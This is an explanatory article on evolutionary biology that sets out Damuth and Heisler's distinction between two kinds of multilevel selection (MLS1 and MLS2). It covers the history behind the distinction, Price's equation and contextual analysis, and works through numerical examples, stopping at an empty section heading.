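# Damuth and Heisler's two kinds of multilevel selection

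## Selection on parts and on wholes before 1982

In natural selection, a trait becomes more common because the organisms that carry it survive and reproduce better than others and pass it on. Charles Darwin described it as a struggle among organisms. But organisms consist of cells, and many live in groups, and biologists have long argued about whether selection also acts on cells and groups. Multilevel selection is selection that involves more than one level, such as organisms and groups.

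In 1988 the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler pointed out that their colleagues had been using the name "multilevel selection" for two different things. One, which biologists now call MLS1, is the effect of belonging to a group on how many offspring an organism leaves. The other, now called MLS2, is whole groups dying out or founding new groups. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) quotes, they blamed "needless controversy" on the failure to keep different goals apart. Most of that controversy dates from the 1960s and 1970s, and their distinction is hard to follow without knowing about it.

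A member is a lower-level unit inside a group, and a collective is the higher-level unit that the members make up. For example, villagers are the members of a village, which is a collective. A villager can have children, while a village can grow, empty out, or send off settlers who found another village. The terms are relative, so they apply at every level. A cell is a member of an organism, and the organism may be a member of a herd.

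### Three conditions, and what can meet them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates ordinary selection with a herd of deer. Some deer run faster than others. The faster ones escape predators more often, so they leave more offspring on average, and those offspring tend to be fast too. Over generations, the herd's average speed rises.

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, argued that a population evolves by natural selection as long as three conditions hold. Individuals must differ from one another (variation). Those differences must go with different rates of survival and reproduction (differences in fitness). Parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability of fitness). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

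Lewontin's three conditions don't specify how offspring come to resemble their parents, so cultural inheritance would satisfy them just as genetic inheritance does. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. The units also don't have to be organisms. If "population" replaces "individual" in Lewontin's wording, the conditions describe how one population increases its share of a species at the expense of the others.

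Lewontin went through the levels one by one, starting at the bottom with molecules. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues had put RNA in a test tube with building blocks and an enzyme that copies it, and copying mistakes produced variants that multiplied at different speeds. When they added a chemical that interferes with copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1; without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Cells meet the conditions when a tumour's fast-dividing lines crowd out normal tissue. Species meet them when the environment changes and some go extinct while others survive.

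Selection can act on one gene at several levels. House mice carry a variant called the *t* allele. A male with one copy passes it to about 85% of his effective sperm instead of the usual half, so selection below the level of the organism makes *t* more common. Selection among organisms reduces its frequency, because a male with two copies of certain forms of it is sterile. Mice also live in very small breeding groups in which one or two males dominate, and a group that happens to have only sterile males dies out, along with its copies of *t*. Lewontin judged the three levels of selection to be more or less equal in strength.

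Selection on a unit that meets the conditions may still have little effect. Lewontin complained that there was plenty of theory about selection at levels other than the organism but almost no direct evidence. He also expected selection on groups to be slow in most cases. Groups are born and die less often than the organisms in them. They also pass on their characteristics less faithfully, because the mixture of types inside a group keeps changing.

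### Altruism and the first theory of group selection

The case for selection on groups rested largely on altruism. Biologists call a behaviour altruistic when it lowers the fitness of the animal that performs it and raises the fitness of others, whatever the animal's motives. In a hypothetical species of herbivore that lives on slow-growing plants, an animal that eats as fast as it can will outbreed altruists in its group that hold back, so fast eating spreads within the group. But a group in which every animal eats this way may strip its food supply and starve, while a group of altruists survives. Lewontin compared this to a run on a bank, where each depositor gains by withdrawing early, but if all of them do it the bank closes and everyone loses.

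For much of the early twentieth century, biologists overlooked the conflict. Gardner (2020) recounts in *Price's equation made clear* that many assumed that what is good for the individual is good for the species, or that selection would favour a trait that helped the species even if it harmed the individual. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the assumption explicit in 1962. He argued that animals use displays to gauge how crowded they are and then limit their own breeding, which spares the population from famine. In a recollection in the interview archive Web of Stories, a biologist credits Wynne-Edwards with seeing that this could be true only if selection favoured some groups over others.

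George C. Williams answered in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). In a passage that Wilson and Wilson later reprinted, he agreed that only selection between groups could explain adaptations that serve the group. He doubted that any such adaptations existed. Lewontin, who thought this the best analysis on the critical side, set out how Williams dealt with the supposed examples. Ageing, supposedly a sacrifice that frees resources for the young, would result anyway from selection within the population for earlier breeding. Alarm calls and maternal care could spread by kin selection, in which a gene for helping relatives becomes more common because relatives tend to carry the same gene. Williams denied that animals regulate their own numbers. He argued that food, weather and the occasional crash explain population sizes well enough, and that the belief that a population sits at its "optimal"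 size rested on little more than ecologists' impression that it was not overcrowded.

Lewontin also argued that a group of altruists is unstable, because a single selfish mutant or immigrant is enough to start the group evolving the other way. Selection among groups can keep up only if groups are small and die out or found colonies about as fast as organisms breed. He knew of two well-documented cases, the *t* allele and myxoma, a virus released in Australia to control rabbits. Myxoma at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected and then grew milder. Each infected rabbit holds a population of virus. Mosquitoes spread the virus and do not bite dead rabbits, so the populations that killed their host quickly left no successors. Group selection in this sense was therefore possible, but it needed unusual circumstances.

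### Trait-groups and species

Everyone in that dispute thought of a group in roughly the same way, as a lasting, mostly isolated population that either survives or goes extinct. David Sloan Wilson dropped this assumption in a short 1975 paper, which he reprinted in his doctoral thesis. In *A Theory of Group Selection*, Wilson (1976) began from the observation that most organisms travel widely during only one stage of life. A caterpillar stays on one or a few plants, but the butterfly it becomes ranges over whole fields. Mating may therefore mix a large population even though the animals compete, feed and are preyed on in small clusters. Wilson called these clusters trait-groups. They form, affect how their members fare, and dissolve when the animals disperse.

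In the model, each carrier of a trait changes its own fitness by one amount, *d*, and the fitness of every other animal in its trait-group by another amount, *r*. If the whole population forms a single trait-group, the trait spreads only when *d* is greater than *r*. If the population is divided into many trait-groups, those with more carriers of a helpful trait contribute more animals to the common pool when everyone disperses. When animals form these groups at random, the trait spreads whenever *d* is above zero, even if the neighbours gain more than the carrier does. When carriers cluster together more than they would by chance, the trait can spread even if *d* is negative, which makes it altruistic in the full sense.

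Wilson stressed that this does not violate individual selection, because the type that wins is always the one whose members have the highest average fitness across all the trait-groups. He also conceded that at its strongest the process is conceptually the same as kin selection and cannot produce any trait that kin selection could not. But he thought such traits could evolve in a wider range of situations, since larvae from unrelated mothers can also share a trait-group.

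Palaeontologists came to selection on collectives for reasons that had little to do with altruism. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed the theory of punctuated equilibria, according to which a species changes quickly when it splits off from its parent species and then stays much the same until it disappears. If species barely change during their lifetimes, it is puzzling that the fossil record shows the average form in a large group of related species drifting in one direction for millions of years. They explained such trends by proposing that some kinds of species last longer or multiply more than others.

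In *A theory of evolution above the species level*, Stanley (1975) named the process species selection and described species as taking the place of organisms, speciation (the splitting off of a new species) that of birth, and extinction that of death. The process favours species that split often or survive for long periods, since such species tend to leave many daughter species.

According to Dresow (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria in the 1970s*, Gould at first complained that Stanley had named something that he and Eldredge had deliberately left unnamed. Within a year he had changed his mind, and Gould and Eldredge (1977), in *Punctuated equilibria*, explained evolutionary trends by the differential success of species. Scholars still disagree about how far Stanley had gone beyond the 1972 paper. Dresow credits him with allowing for selection on properties of the species itself, such as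 how widely it is spread, but Lieberman and Vrba (2005), in *Stephen Jay Gould on species selection*, read him as describing species that succeed because their organisms are better adapted.

### Price's equation

George Price, a chemist by training who had turned to evolutionary theory in London, devised a formula that describes any kind of selection. Price (1970) presented it as describing changes in gene frequency but noted that it applies equally well outside genetics. For example, if the chance of passing a college course depends on IQ, the formula gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter the course and those who complete it.

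In the notation that Gardner uses, the equation for a single level is

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

The letter *i* labels the parents, and zᵢ is the trait of parent *i*, for example its height. The relative fitness wᵢ is that parent's number of offspring divided by the average number, so it averages 1 over all parents. Δzᵢ is the average trait of the parent's offspring minus the parent's own trait. E means the average over all parents. Cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and here it equals the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. On the left, Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from parents to offspring.

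Four plants that reproduce without mating are enough to see it work.

| Plant | Height (z) | Offspring | Relative fitness (w) | Height of offspring | Difference (Δz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 20 cm | 2 | 1 | 20 cm | 0 |
| 3 | 30 cm | 2 | 1 | 30 cm | 0 |
| 4 | 40 cm | 4 | 2 | 36 cm | −4 cm |

The parents average 25 cm. The average of w times z is (0 + 20 + 30 + 80) / 4 = 32.5 cm, so the covariance is 32.5 − 25 = 7.5 cm. This selection term is positive because taller plants left more offspring. The second term, which accounts for transmission, is (0 + 0 + 0 − 8) / 4 = −2 cm, because the tallest plant's offspring were shorter than their parent. The two terms add up to a rise of 5.5 cm, which matches the eight offspring's average of 30.5 cm.

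This sum reflects all of Lewontin's conditions. The covariance would be zero if height did not vary or had no link to number of offspring. Without heritability, the transmission term would cancel the covariance term. If every offspring grew to 25 cm whatever its parent's height, the transmission term would be −7.5 cm and the average would not change.

The equation is always true because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that someone learning the game does need to hear this. He values the equation as a general definition of selection, and thinks a prediction would require a model of the particular case. This is a fair defence, but it also means that the equation can include a covariance between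 height and fitness without showing that height caused anything.

### The fittest group

The same evolutionary change can also be described in more than one way. Gardner holds that kin selection and group selection are two ways of dividing up the same covariance between trait and fitness. Philosophers give two main answers to the question of whether every dispute about levels of selection is a choice between descriptions of the same change.

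Realism about levels is the view that in any given case there is a fact about which level or levels selection acts on. If one biologist attributes a change entirely to selection among groups and another attributes it entirely to selection among organisms, a realist concludes that at least one of them is wrong.

Conventionalism is the view that there is no such fact. A conventionalist would say that the two biologists have described the same change in different ways and may choose whichever description is more convenient.

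The label *i* in Price's equation can stand for anything that leaves successors, including a village, but someone then has to decide what counts as a village's offspring. By 1982 biologists were using two answers. Wilson counted organisms. His trait-groups dissolve every generation and leave no daughter groups, so he could measure a trait-group's success only by how many offspring its members left. Lewontin, writing about populations, treated a group as surviving while any members remained and as reproducing when it budded off a new colony. Stanley likewise counted daughter species.

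Gardner (2015) observes in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* that counting descendant individuals and counting descendant groups give different results when groups vary in size. Suppose two villages have 100 people each. The first leaves 300 descendants, who all stay and form one large village. The second leaves 150, who spread out over three villages of 50. The first village has twice as many descendants as the second, but a third as many descendant villages.

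## The two kinds as defined in 1988

A biologist can measure a group's success by its descendant organisms or by its descendant groups. Three works published between 1982 and 1987 made much the same distinction before Damuth and Heisler did. Philosophers used it mainly to argue about which kind of success should be called "group selection". Damuth and Heisler asked instead which kind a researcher should study to answer a given question.

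### Forerunners

Arnold and Fristrup (1982), in *The Theory of Evolution by Natural Selection*, applied the logic of selection to units at any level, as Lewontin had. They extended Price's equation to several levels and warned that choosing a single measure of evolutionary change limits how selection at other levels can appear. Suppose the measure is the average height of all the plants in a region. If patches of tall plants split into more patches without leaving more plants, the average stays the same and doesn't reflect the success of the tall patches.

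Mayo and Gilinsky (1987) report in *Models of Group Selection* that Arnold and Fristrup also distinguished "a group (treatment) effect on individual fitness" from "selection between groups as units". In the statistics of experiments, a treatment is something a researcher does to a whole batch of subjects, such as fertilising one field but not the next. A group that works like a treatment is a condition its members live under. When selection acts between groups as units, the groups themselves succeed or fail.

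In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober defined group selection by its effects on the members of groups. Groups must differ in some property, a common influence must act on all of them, and belonging to a group with the property must be a positive causal factor in the survival and reproduction of organisms, meaning that it helps at least one member and harms none. He imagined several populations, each with members of a single height. Organisms in the taller populations leave more offspring because of their population's average height, not their own. Sober concluded that selection was acting on the groups for their average height. He said that groups need not die out or found colonies for this to happen, and he only briefly discussed, in his last chapter, models in which groups found new groups.

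House mice with the *t* allele also fit Sober's definition. Females mate only inside their group, so none can breed if all the group's males are sterile. The males would be sterile in any group. Membership in such a group therefore harms the females and makes no difference to the males, which is enough for Sober to count membership as a negative causal factor and the case as group selection. Lewontin had described the same mice in terms of groups that die out. The same case could illustrate either kind, which may partly explain why biologists took so long to separate them.

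Mayo, a philosopher, and Gilinsky, a geologist, called the average fitness of the organisms in a group its group-individual fitness, and the average number of entirely new groups it produces its group-group fitness. Both are expected values, meaning averages over many hypothetical repetitions, so a fit group can still leave no descendants if it is unlucky. In their example, a group of flying beetles has higher group-individual fitness because its members are fitter on average, but a group of flightless beetles has higher group-group fitness because it founds 100 new groups on average, compared with 10 for the flying group.

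They sorted models of group selection accordingly. Type I models explain why some groups produce members faster than others, and type II models explain why some groups produce new groups faster. In their view, only a type II model can describe a process separate from selection among individuals.

Their case against type I relies largely on variations of Sober's examples. In one, a tall animal in a tall group would have done better among short animals, where it could escape a predator more easily. Because membership harms this one animal, Sober's definition no longer counts the case as group selection, even though the group affects every other member as before. The definition is also too broad. In 1985 a person in Ethiopia was far less able to avoid starvation than a person in the United States, whatever their characteristics. Sober's definition seems to count this as group selection between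 the two countries. Mayo and Gilinsky suggested that biologists would see it as ordinary individual selection among people in different surroundings.

A different definition of cause, such as one based on whether membership helps on average, could handle the example of the tall animal. The starvation example is harder to resolve, because a group is always part of its members' surroundings and Sober's definition does not specify when surroundings become a group. Mayo and Gilinsky made a similar point about the mice. If biologists had known from the start that females mate only within their group, they could have assigned every mouse the right fitness, and there would have been no further process to discover.

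For Mayo and Gilinsky, even a type II model counted as group selection only if groups had a heritable difference in group-group fitness with neither of two causes. The first was a difference in the average fitness of the groups' members. For example, if groups send out settlers whenever they become crowded, a group whose members breed faster will fill up sooner and found more groups, but selection among individuals may explain why they breed faster. The second was that founding new groups benefits the members of one group more than those of another. For example, if some animals need food plants that grow in scattered patches, those that move away do better, and a tendency to move away spreads among them by ordinary selection. By this test, extinction among species appeared not to count at all, since a species goes extinct when its members die.

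### Two research traditions

Damuth and Heisler defined MLS2 broadly. It covers the extinction of groups as well as the founding of new ones, and it does not require "emergent" properties, which belong to the group as a whole and not to any member. They could define it this broadly because they weren't trying to decide which kind of group selection was the genuine one.

Damuth and Heisler started from two separate traditions that had extended natural selection to levels above the organism. Researchers studying group selection usually tried to explain how a trait of organisms could spread, while those studying species selection usually tried to explain why some kinds of species came to outnumber others. Both groups had to deal with selection at several levels at once, but Damuth and Heisler thought that different goals and different data had kept them from sharing a theory.

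A biologist who studies living birds can count the young each bird raises and record which flock it belongs to. A palaeontologist who studies fossil clams can see roughly when a species appears in the rocks and when it disappears, but has little hope of finding out how many offspring a particular clam left. Each will naturally define success by what they can count, which is offspring for the biologist and species for the palaeontologist.

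Damuth and Heisler defined the two kinds by what the investigator is interested in. In MLS1, the interest is in the effects of group membership on individual fitness, and in MLS2 it is in the groups' own tendencies to go extinct or found new groups, which Damuth and Heisler called "group fitness". Later authors use that term for both kinds, and Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, follows the philosopher Samir Okasha in numbering the two meanings. Collective fitness 1 is the average number of offspring members a collective leaves per member, and collective fitness 2 is the number of offspring collectives it leaves.

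Based on these definitions, Damuth and Heisler advised that MLS1 is usually the better choice for studying group selection in living organisms, and that MLS2 is the most fruitful way to think about species selection. Wilson's trait-groups are the kind of case they assigned to MLS1. A year earlier, they had recommended that this kind of work use contextual analysis, a statistical method that separates the effect of an organism's own trait from that of its group. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they hoped the method would give the debate a basis in empirical research after two decades of speculation.

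Stanley's theory is just as clearly a case of MLS2, since he compared species by how often they split and how long they last. Jeler (2020), in *Explanatory goals and explanatory means in multilevel selection theory*, accepts that species could in theory be studied through MLS1 too, by asking how belonging to one species rather than another affects an organism's fitness. But Jeler cites Damuth and Heisler for practical difficulties that look insurmountable. Damuth and Heisler also argued that researchers cannot use fossils to test the "effect hypothesis" that species succeed only because of how well their organisms do.

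### Five points of comparison

The two kinds of multilevel selection differ in what biologists count, how they define group fitness, the unit they measure it in, whether groups must produce offspring groups, and what they are trying to explain.

| | MLS1 | MLS2 |
|---|---|---|
| What biologists count | Members | Collectives |
| Meaning of group fitness | How well the members of a group reproduce | How well the group itself survives and founds new groups |
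| Unit of group fitness | Offspring members per member | Offspring collectives per collective |
| Identifiable parent and offspring groups | Not necessary | Necessary |
| What they explain | Why a trait becomes more or less common among members | Why a trait becomes more or less common among collectives |

In MLS1, the fitness of both members and groups is measured in offspring members, so a biologist can calculate a group's fitness by averaging over its members. In MLS2, a member's fitness is its number of offspring organisms and a group's fitness is its number of offspring groups, so calculating one from the other also requires knowing how the offspring divide into groups.

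The requirement that groups have parents and offspring of their own does the most to limit where MLS2 applies. Measuring collective fitness 1 requires only knowing which organisms lived together and how many offspring each left, wherever those offspring went. Measuring collective fitness 2 also requires identifying which old groups produced which new ones, and for many populations there is no good way to do this.

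In a hypothetical population, newts live in four ponds. Every generation, all the young newts leave, mix, and settle at random in four ponds, so each new pond contains newts from all four old ones. If an old pond counts as a parent of every new pond to which it supplied any newts, each old pond has four offspring. The old ponds are then equally fit, even if one supplied half of all the newts. Credit could instead be divided in proportion to the newts supplied, so that a pond that supplied half the newts gets credit for half of each new pond, or two ponds in total. But this total is just the pond's share of the newts multiplied by the number of ponds, so it adds no information beyond a count of the newts.

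Most populations fall between this case and a clean line of descent. As Jeler recounts, the biologist Michael Wade described both ends of the range in 1978. In his "propagule pool", each new group comes from a single parent group, much as a bacterium comes from a single bacterium. In his "migrant pool", the members of all the groups mix before new groups form, as the newts do. Jeler concedes that any cut-off between the two may well seem arbitrary. For convenience, he places it at about two parent groups, by analogy with sexual reproduction. The populations for which collective fitness 2 makes sense therefore have no sharp boundary. It clearly makes sense for a species that splits in two and for a village founded by settlers from one other village, but probably not for a town whose first inhabitants came from twenty villages.

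### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B have 10 members each. All the members reproduce and die, and their offspring form new groups. A leaves 30 offspring, who form 2 groups of 15. B leaves 20 offspring, who form 4 groups of 5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Offspring members | 30 | 20 |
| Daughter groups | 2 groups of 15 | 4 groups of 5 |
| Collective fitness 1 | 30 / 10 = 3 | 20 / 10 = 2 |
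| Collective fitness 2 | 2 | 4 |

A is fitter by collective fitness 1, and B is fitter by collective fitness 2. Both results are correct and describe the same births.

Whether a trait is spreading can depend on whether we count organisms or groups. Suppose that everyone in A is red, everyone in B is blue, and offspring have the same colour as their parents. The share of organisms that are red rises from half to 30 out of 50, or 60%, while the share of groups that are red falls from half to 2 out of 6, or 33%. If red counts as 1 and blue as 0, the selection term in Price's equation is +0.1 for organisms and about −0.17 for groups. The transmission term is zero in both cases because colour never changes between parent and offspring.

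The disagreement comes entirely from the sizes of the groups. Let *n* be the number of members that a group has at the start, *m* the number of offspring they leave, and *s* the size of each daughter group. Then

collective fitness 1 = *m* / *n*

collective fitness 2 = *m* / *s*

and therefore

collective fitness 2 = collective fitness 1 × *n* / *s*

For A this gives 3 × 10/15 = 2, and for B it gives 2 × 10/5 = 4.

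Now suppose that group size is fixed at 10. A's 30 offspring form three groups and B's 20 form two, so *n* / *s* is 1 and the two kinds of fitness are equal. Red makes up 60% of both the organisms and the groups. The rankings also agree when daughter groups differ in size from their parents, as long as all the daughter groups are the same size. If they all have 5 members, A leaves six groups and B leaves four. Each group's collective fitness 2 is then twice its collective fitness 1, and A still ranks first. In general, when *n* and *s* are the same for every group, collective fitness 2 is collective fitness 1 multiplied by a positive constant, so both rank the groups in the same order.

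Bourrat notes that the two remain proportional in a large population even if the size of daughter groups is partly random. For example, a typical daughter group may have three members, while some have two and others ten. The ranking can reverse, however, if some kinds of parent group systematically produce smaller daughter groups than others. Mayo and Gilinsky's beetles would need a large difference. If both groups start at the same size and all their offspring leave to found new groups, the flightless beetles divide fewer offspring among ten times as many groups, so their new groups must be less than a tenth the size of the flying beetles' groups.

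Bourrat first describes collective fitness 1 as the total number of offspring members and then, in a model where all collectives are the same size, as the average per member. The two measures can disagree when groups start at different sizes. A group of 50 that leaves 100 offspring has a larger total than a group of 10 that leaves 30, but it has only 2 offspring per member, compared with 3 in the smaller group. Because the total partly reflects a group's starting size, the average is closer to what Damuth and Heisler wanted to know, which was how belonging to a group affects an individual.

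### Two approaches or two processes

Damuth and Heisler insisted that neither kind represents the entire process of multilevel selection. In the example, the number of offspring each member leaves (three in A, two in B) does not determine how many groups there will be, and the number of groups each group leaves (two for A, four for B) does not determine how many organisms there will be. They also held that both kinds are aspects of any multilevel selection situation and are legitimate approaches suited to different questions.

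The word "any" is hard to reconcile with the newt example. Old ponds have no offspring in the sense that MLS2 requires, so it is unclear what the MLS2 aspect of their situation would be. One could reply that the ponds do have group fitnesses, but that these are equal or add nothing to the count of newts. That would preserve the claim but make it rather uninformative for populations that mix completely. The claim is most convincing for groups like A and B, where descent is clear and a biologist could make either kind of count.

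These statements seem to describe two viewpoints. Bourrat reads them this way and says that the distinction originally served to account for different ways of thinking about multilevel selection. But the wording of the 1988 paper was not entirely consistent. Jeler points out that Damuth and Heisler sometimes wrote of "the process referred to by" multilevel selection 1 or 2. They also asked researchers to determine whether each process occurs in a particular case and how strong it is, though a viewpoint can't occur or have a strength.

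Later readers often took the distinction to be between processes. Pigliucci (2010), in *Okasha's evolution and the levels of selection*, credited Damuth and Heisler with showing that theorists had conflated "two distinct processes". He described the collective in MLS1 as part of the environment in which its members evolve, and called species selection a very different process. Okasha maintains that the difference is factual. Others see less of a difference, including Simpson, Halling and Leventhal (2025), who treat the various forms of multilevel selection as versions of one basic process in *Levels of selection and macroevolution in organisms, colonies, and species*.

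Jeler traces some of the confusion to using the same two names for goals and for means. A goal is what a biologist wants to explain, such as the spread of a trait among organisms or among groups. A means is the kind of group selection used to explain it. Jeler argues that goals and means do not have to match, and that more than one kind of group selection can help explain why an individual trait evolves. It is natural to assume instead that effects on members always explain the traits of members and the multiplication of groups always explains the traits of groups.

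An explanation can have an MLS1 goal and still rely on an MLS2 process. Lewontin wanted to explain how common the *t* allele is among house mice, which is a question about members and so an MLS1 goal. Part of his answer was that groups with only sterile males die out, and group extinction defines MLS2. The early theory of altruism likewise explained why animals might hold back from overeating by pointing to groups that starved. These explanations pose no problem if "MLS1" names only the question. If it also names the only process that can answer the question, the definition rules them out, although nobody has shown that anything is wrong with them.

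The scope of MLS2 is also ambiguous. The focal level is the level whose units one counts to tell whether evolution has occurred. In MLS1, this is the members' level. For MLS2, Okasha treated only the collectives as focal in a 2005 paper, but he treated both levels as focal in a 2011 précis of his book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*. Under the 2005 version, an MLS2 study of groups A and B would cover only the fall in the share of red groups from a half to a third. Under the 2011 version, it would also cover the rise in the share of red organisms from 50% to 60%, so it would find evolution in opposite directions at the two levels.

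## Measuring a group's effect on its members' fitness

A young tree gets more light if it is tall and less if its neighbors are tall, so the number of seeds it leaves may depend on both its own height and the average height of its group. MLS1 concerns the group's effect. Comparing tall groups with short ones does not isolate this effect, because tall trees may leave more seeds whatever group they are in. Biologists have two main methods for separating the effects, which sometimes lead to different conclusions about whether there is any group selection.

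### Contextual analysis

Social scientists face a similar problem when they ask whether pupils do well because of their own abilities or because of their school. In *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*, Heisler and Damuth (1987) adapted a technique social scientists use, contextual analysis, to natural selection. They built on a 1983 paper by Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, who had used regression to find out which of several correlated traits affects fitness. If tall plants also tend to have large leaves, for example, a regression can estimate the effect of height among plants whose leaves are the same size. Heisler and Damuth added traits of the group to the regression to find out whether differences in individual fitness depend on group membership and, if so, which properties of the group are responsible.

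The simplest version of the regression is

w = a + b₁z + b₂Z

Here w is an individual's number of offspring, z is its own trait, and Z is the average of that trait in its group. The constant a is the expected number of offspring when z and Z are both zero. The coefficient b₁ is the expected difference in offspring between two individuals whose own traits differ by one unit but whose groups have the same average. The coefficient b₂ is the expected difference in offspring between two individuals who have the same trait value but whose groups' averages differ by one unit. Researchers fit the equation to data by choosing the values of a, b₁ and b₂ that minimize the sum of the squared errors. They can also replace Z with a property that no single member has, such as how crowded the group is.

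If b₂ is zero, knowing an individual's group doesn't help predict its fitness once we know its own trait. Heisler and Damuth therefore made a non-zero b₂ a condition for group selection. In *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, Okasha (2004) stresses that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a regression measures associations and selection is a causal process. The groups must also differ in Z, since otherwise they all affect their members the same way.

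### Two groups of altruists

The other method is a two-level version of Price's equation, which he published in 1972. If all groups are the same size and offspring have the same trait as their parents, then

Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) / w̄ + E[Cov(w, z)] / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of offspring in the whole population and W is a group's average number of offspring per member, or collective fitness 1. The between-group term, Cov(W, Z) / w̄, is positive if groups with a high average trait leave more offspring per member. For the within-group term, one calculates the covariance of w and z inside each group and then averages over the groups. According to Okasha, Price and several later biologists took the between-group term to be the effect of group selection and the within-group term to be the effect of individual selection.

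Suppose that there are two groups of 100, one with 80 altruists and one with 20. Altruists have z = 1 and selfish members have z = 0, so Z is the share of altruists in a group. Fitness follows the rule

w = 1 + 2Z − 0.2z

Each individual has one offspring, plus up to two more depending on how many altruists are in its group. Altruists each give up 0.2 offspring.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
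| Altruists at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Offspring per altruist | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Offspring per selfish member | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 192 of 244 | 24 of 136 |
| Share of altruists among the offspring | 78.7% | 17.6% |

The share of altruists falls in both groups, from 80% to 78.7% in one and from 20% to 17.6% in the other. Yet 216 of the 380 offspring are altruists, so their overall share rises from 50% to 56.8%. This can happen because the group with more altruists leaves far more offspring.

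Members of the two groups average 2.44 and 1.36 offspring, which gives a covariance between W and Z of 0.162 in Price's equation. The covariance between w and z inside each group is −0.032. Dividing both covariances by the overall average of 1.9 offspring gives +0.085 between groups and −0.017 within them, which add up to the rise of 0.068.

The regression returns b₂ = 2 and b₁ = −0.2, the numbers in the rule. Each coefficient's contribution to the change is the coefficient times a variance, which measures spread around an average, divided by w̄. The group's contribution is b₂ × Var(Z) / w̄ = 2 × 0.09 / 1.9 = +0.095. The individual's is b₁ × Var(z) / w̄ = −0.2 × 0.25 / 1.9 = −0.026. Apart from rounding, the total is again 0.068.

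Altruists therefore spread if the share of all variation that lies between groups, Var(Z) / Var(z), is greater than the cost divided by the benefit, or 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. In this example, the share is 0.36. If the offspring mixed and formed new groups of 100 at random, the share would be about 0.01, and altruism would start to decline. W. D. Hamilton's 1964 rule for kin selection has the same form, with relatedness in place of the share of variation. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, argues that relatedness is one of several reasons why groups differ. Others include culture, shared diseases and the policing of members who don't conform.

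### Where the methods disagree

The two methods divide the same total differently. Price's between-group term is (b₁ + b₂) × Var(Z) / w̄, while the group term in contextual analysis is only b₂ × Var(Z) / w̄. Price's term includes b₁ because a group's output depends partly on how its members' own traits affect their own fitness. The difference matters little in the altruism example, but under other rules, whether there is group selection depends on which method is used.

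Suppose now that z = 1 means tall and z = 0 means short, and that the two groups of 100 contain 80 and 20 tall organisms.

| Fitness rule | Total change | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Regression: group | Regression: individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 + z | +0.167 | +0.060 | +0.107 | 0 | +0.167 |
| w = 1 + z − Z | +0.160 | 0 | +0.160 | −0.090 | +0.250 |

Under w = 1 + z, a tall organism has two offspring and a short one has one, regardless of group. The mostly tall group still produces 180 offspring and the mostly short group 120, so Price's between-group term is positive. This is a cross-level byproduct, a correlation between trait and fitness at one level that results from selection at another. Okasha, who credits Sober with an example of this kind, thinks most people would say it involves no group selection.

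Okasha finds it implausible to defend Price's method by saying that group selection just means that some groups leave more offspring than others, because the debate has always been about groups' effects on individuals, as the interest in altruism shows. Sober and David Sloan Wilson had a better defence, which was to count organisms as a group only if they affect one another's fitness, so this example has no groups to select. But their definition doesn't remove the byproduct when members do interact. The altruists form groups by this definition, and Price's between-group term is still smaller than the group's contribution in the regression (0.085 against 0.095), because altruists lose fitness by helping and groups with more altruists lose more.

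Under w = 1 + z − Z, each group leaves exactly 100 offspring. Biologists call this soft selection. It can occur if each group has a fixed supply of food and larger members take more of it. Price's equation shows no group selection because the groups leave equal numbers of offspring, but the regression gives b₂ = −1 because a tall organism has 1.8 offspring in the mostly short group and only 1.2 in the mostly tall one.

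The regression's result seems to contradict Lewontin's rule that selection at any level requires differences in fitness at that level. Okasha replies that the rule certainly holds for collective fitness 2, but that whether it holds for collective fitness 1 is the point in dispute. Goodnight says that the groups are equally fit because group selection cancels out the advantage that individual selection gives to groups of large members, just as a rope may stay still because two teams are pulling equally hard. The comparison works if there are two opposing causes. If members simply divide a fixed amount of food, competition within the group seems to be the only cause.

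Okasha sided with contextual analysis in this paper, but in *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (2004) he found no available method wholly satisfactory. By 2006 he preferred Price's equation for soft selection. In *Generalizing Contextual Analysis* (2016), Bourrat rejects both methods. He argues that Price's equation cannot detect byproducts and that contextual analysis violates the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. He recommends hierarchical linear models, a related family of regressions that social scientists use to study individuals in groups.

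Thies and Watson (2019), in *Identifying causes of social evolution*, trace the disagreement between contextual analysis and Price's equation to different assumptions about causes. In their example, chicks that beg loudly get more worms but make a cat more likely to find the nest, which endangers every chick in it. Contextual analysis assumes that the worms a chick gets depend only on how loudly it begs, so a loud nest receives more worms in total. Price's equation assumes that they depend on how loudly it begs compared with its nestmates, so a loud nest and a quiet one receive the same number. The two methods therefore leave different amounts of fitness to be explained by the group.

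Thies and Watson conclude that only an experiment can show which assumption is right in a given case. For example, one could quieten a chick's nestmates and see whether the chick gets more worms. Martins and Nomura (2026) likewise hold in *Beyond formal equivalence* that neither method's algebra is enough to identify causes. This seems right, and it makes soft selection less puzzling. When the amount of food is fixed, b₂ correctly predicts that an organism would do better among smaller neighbours, but this does not establish any cause beyond competition for food.

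### Evidence from plants and animals

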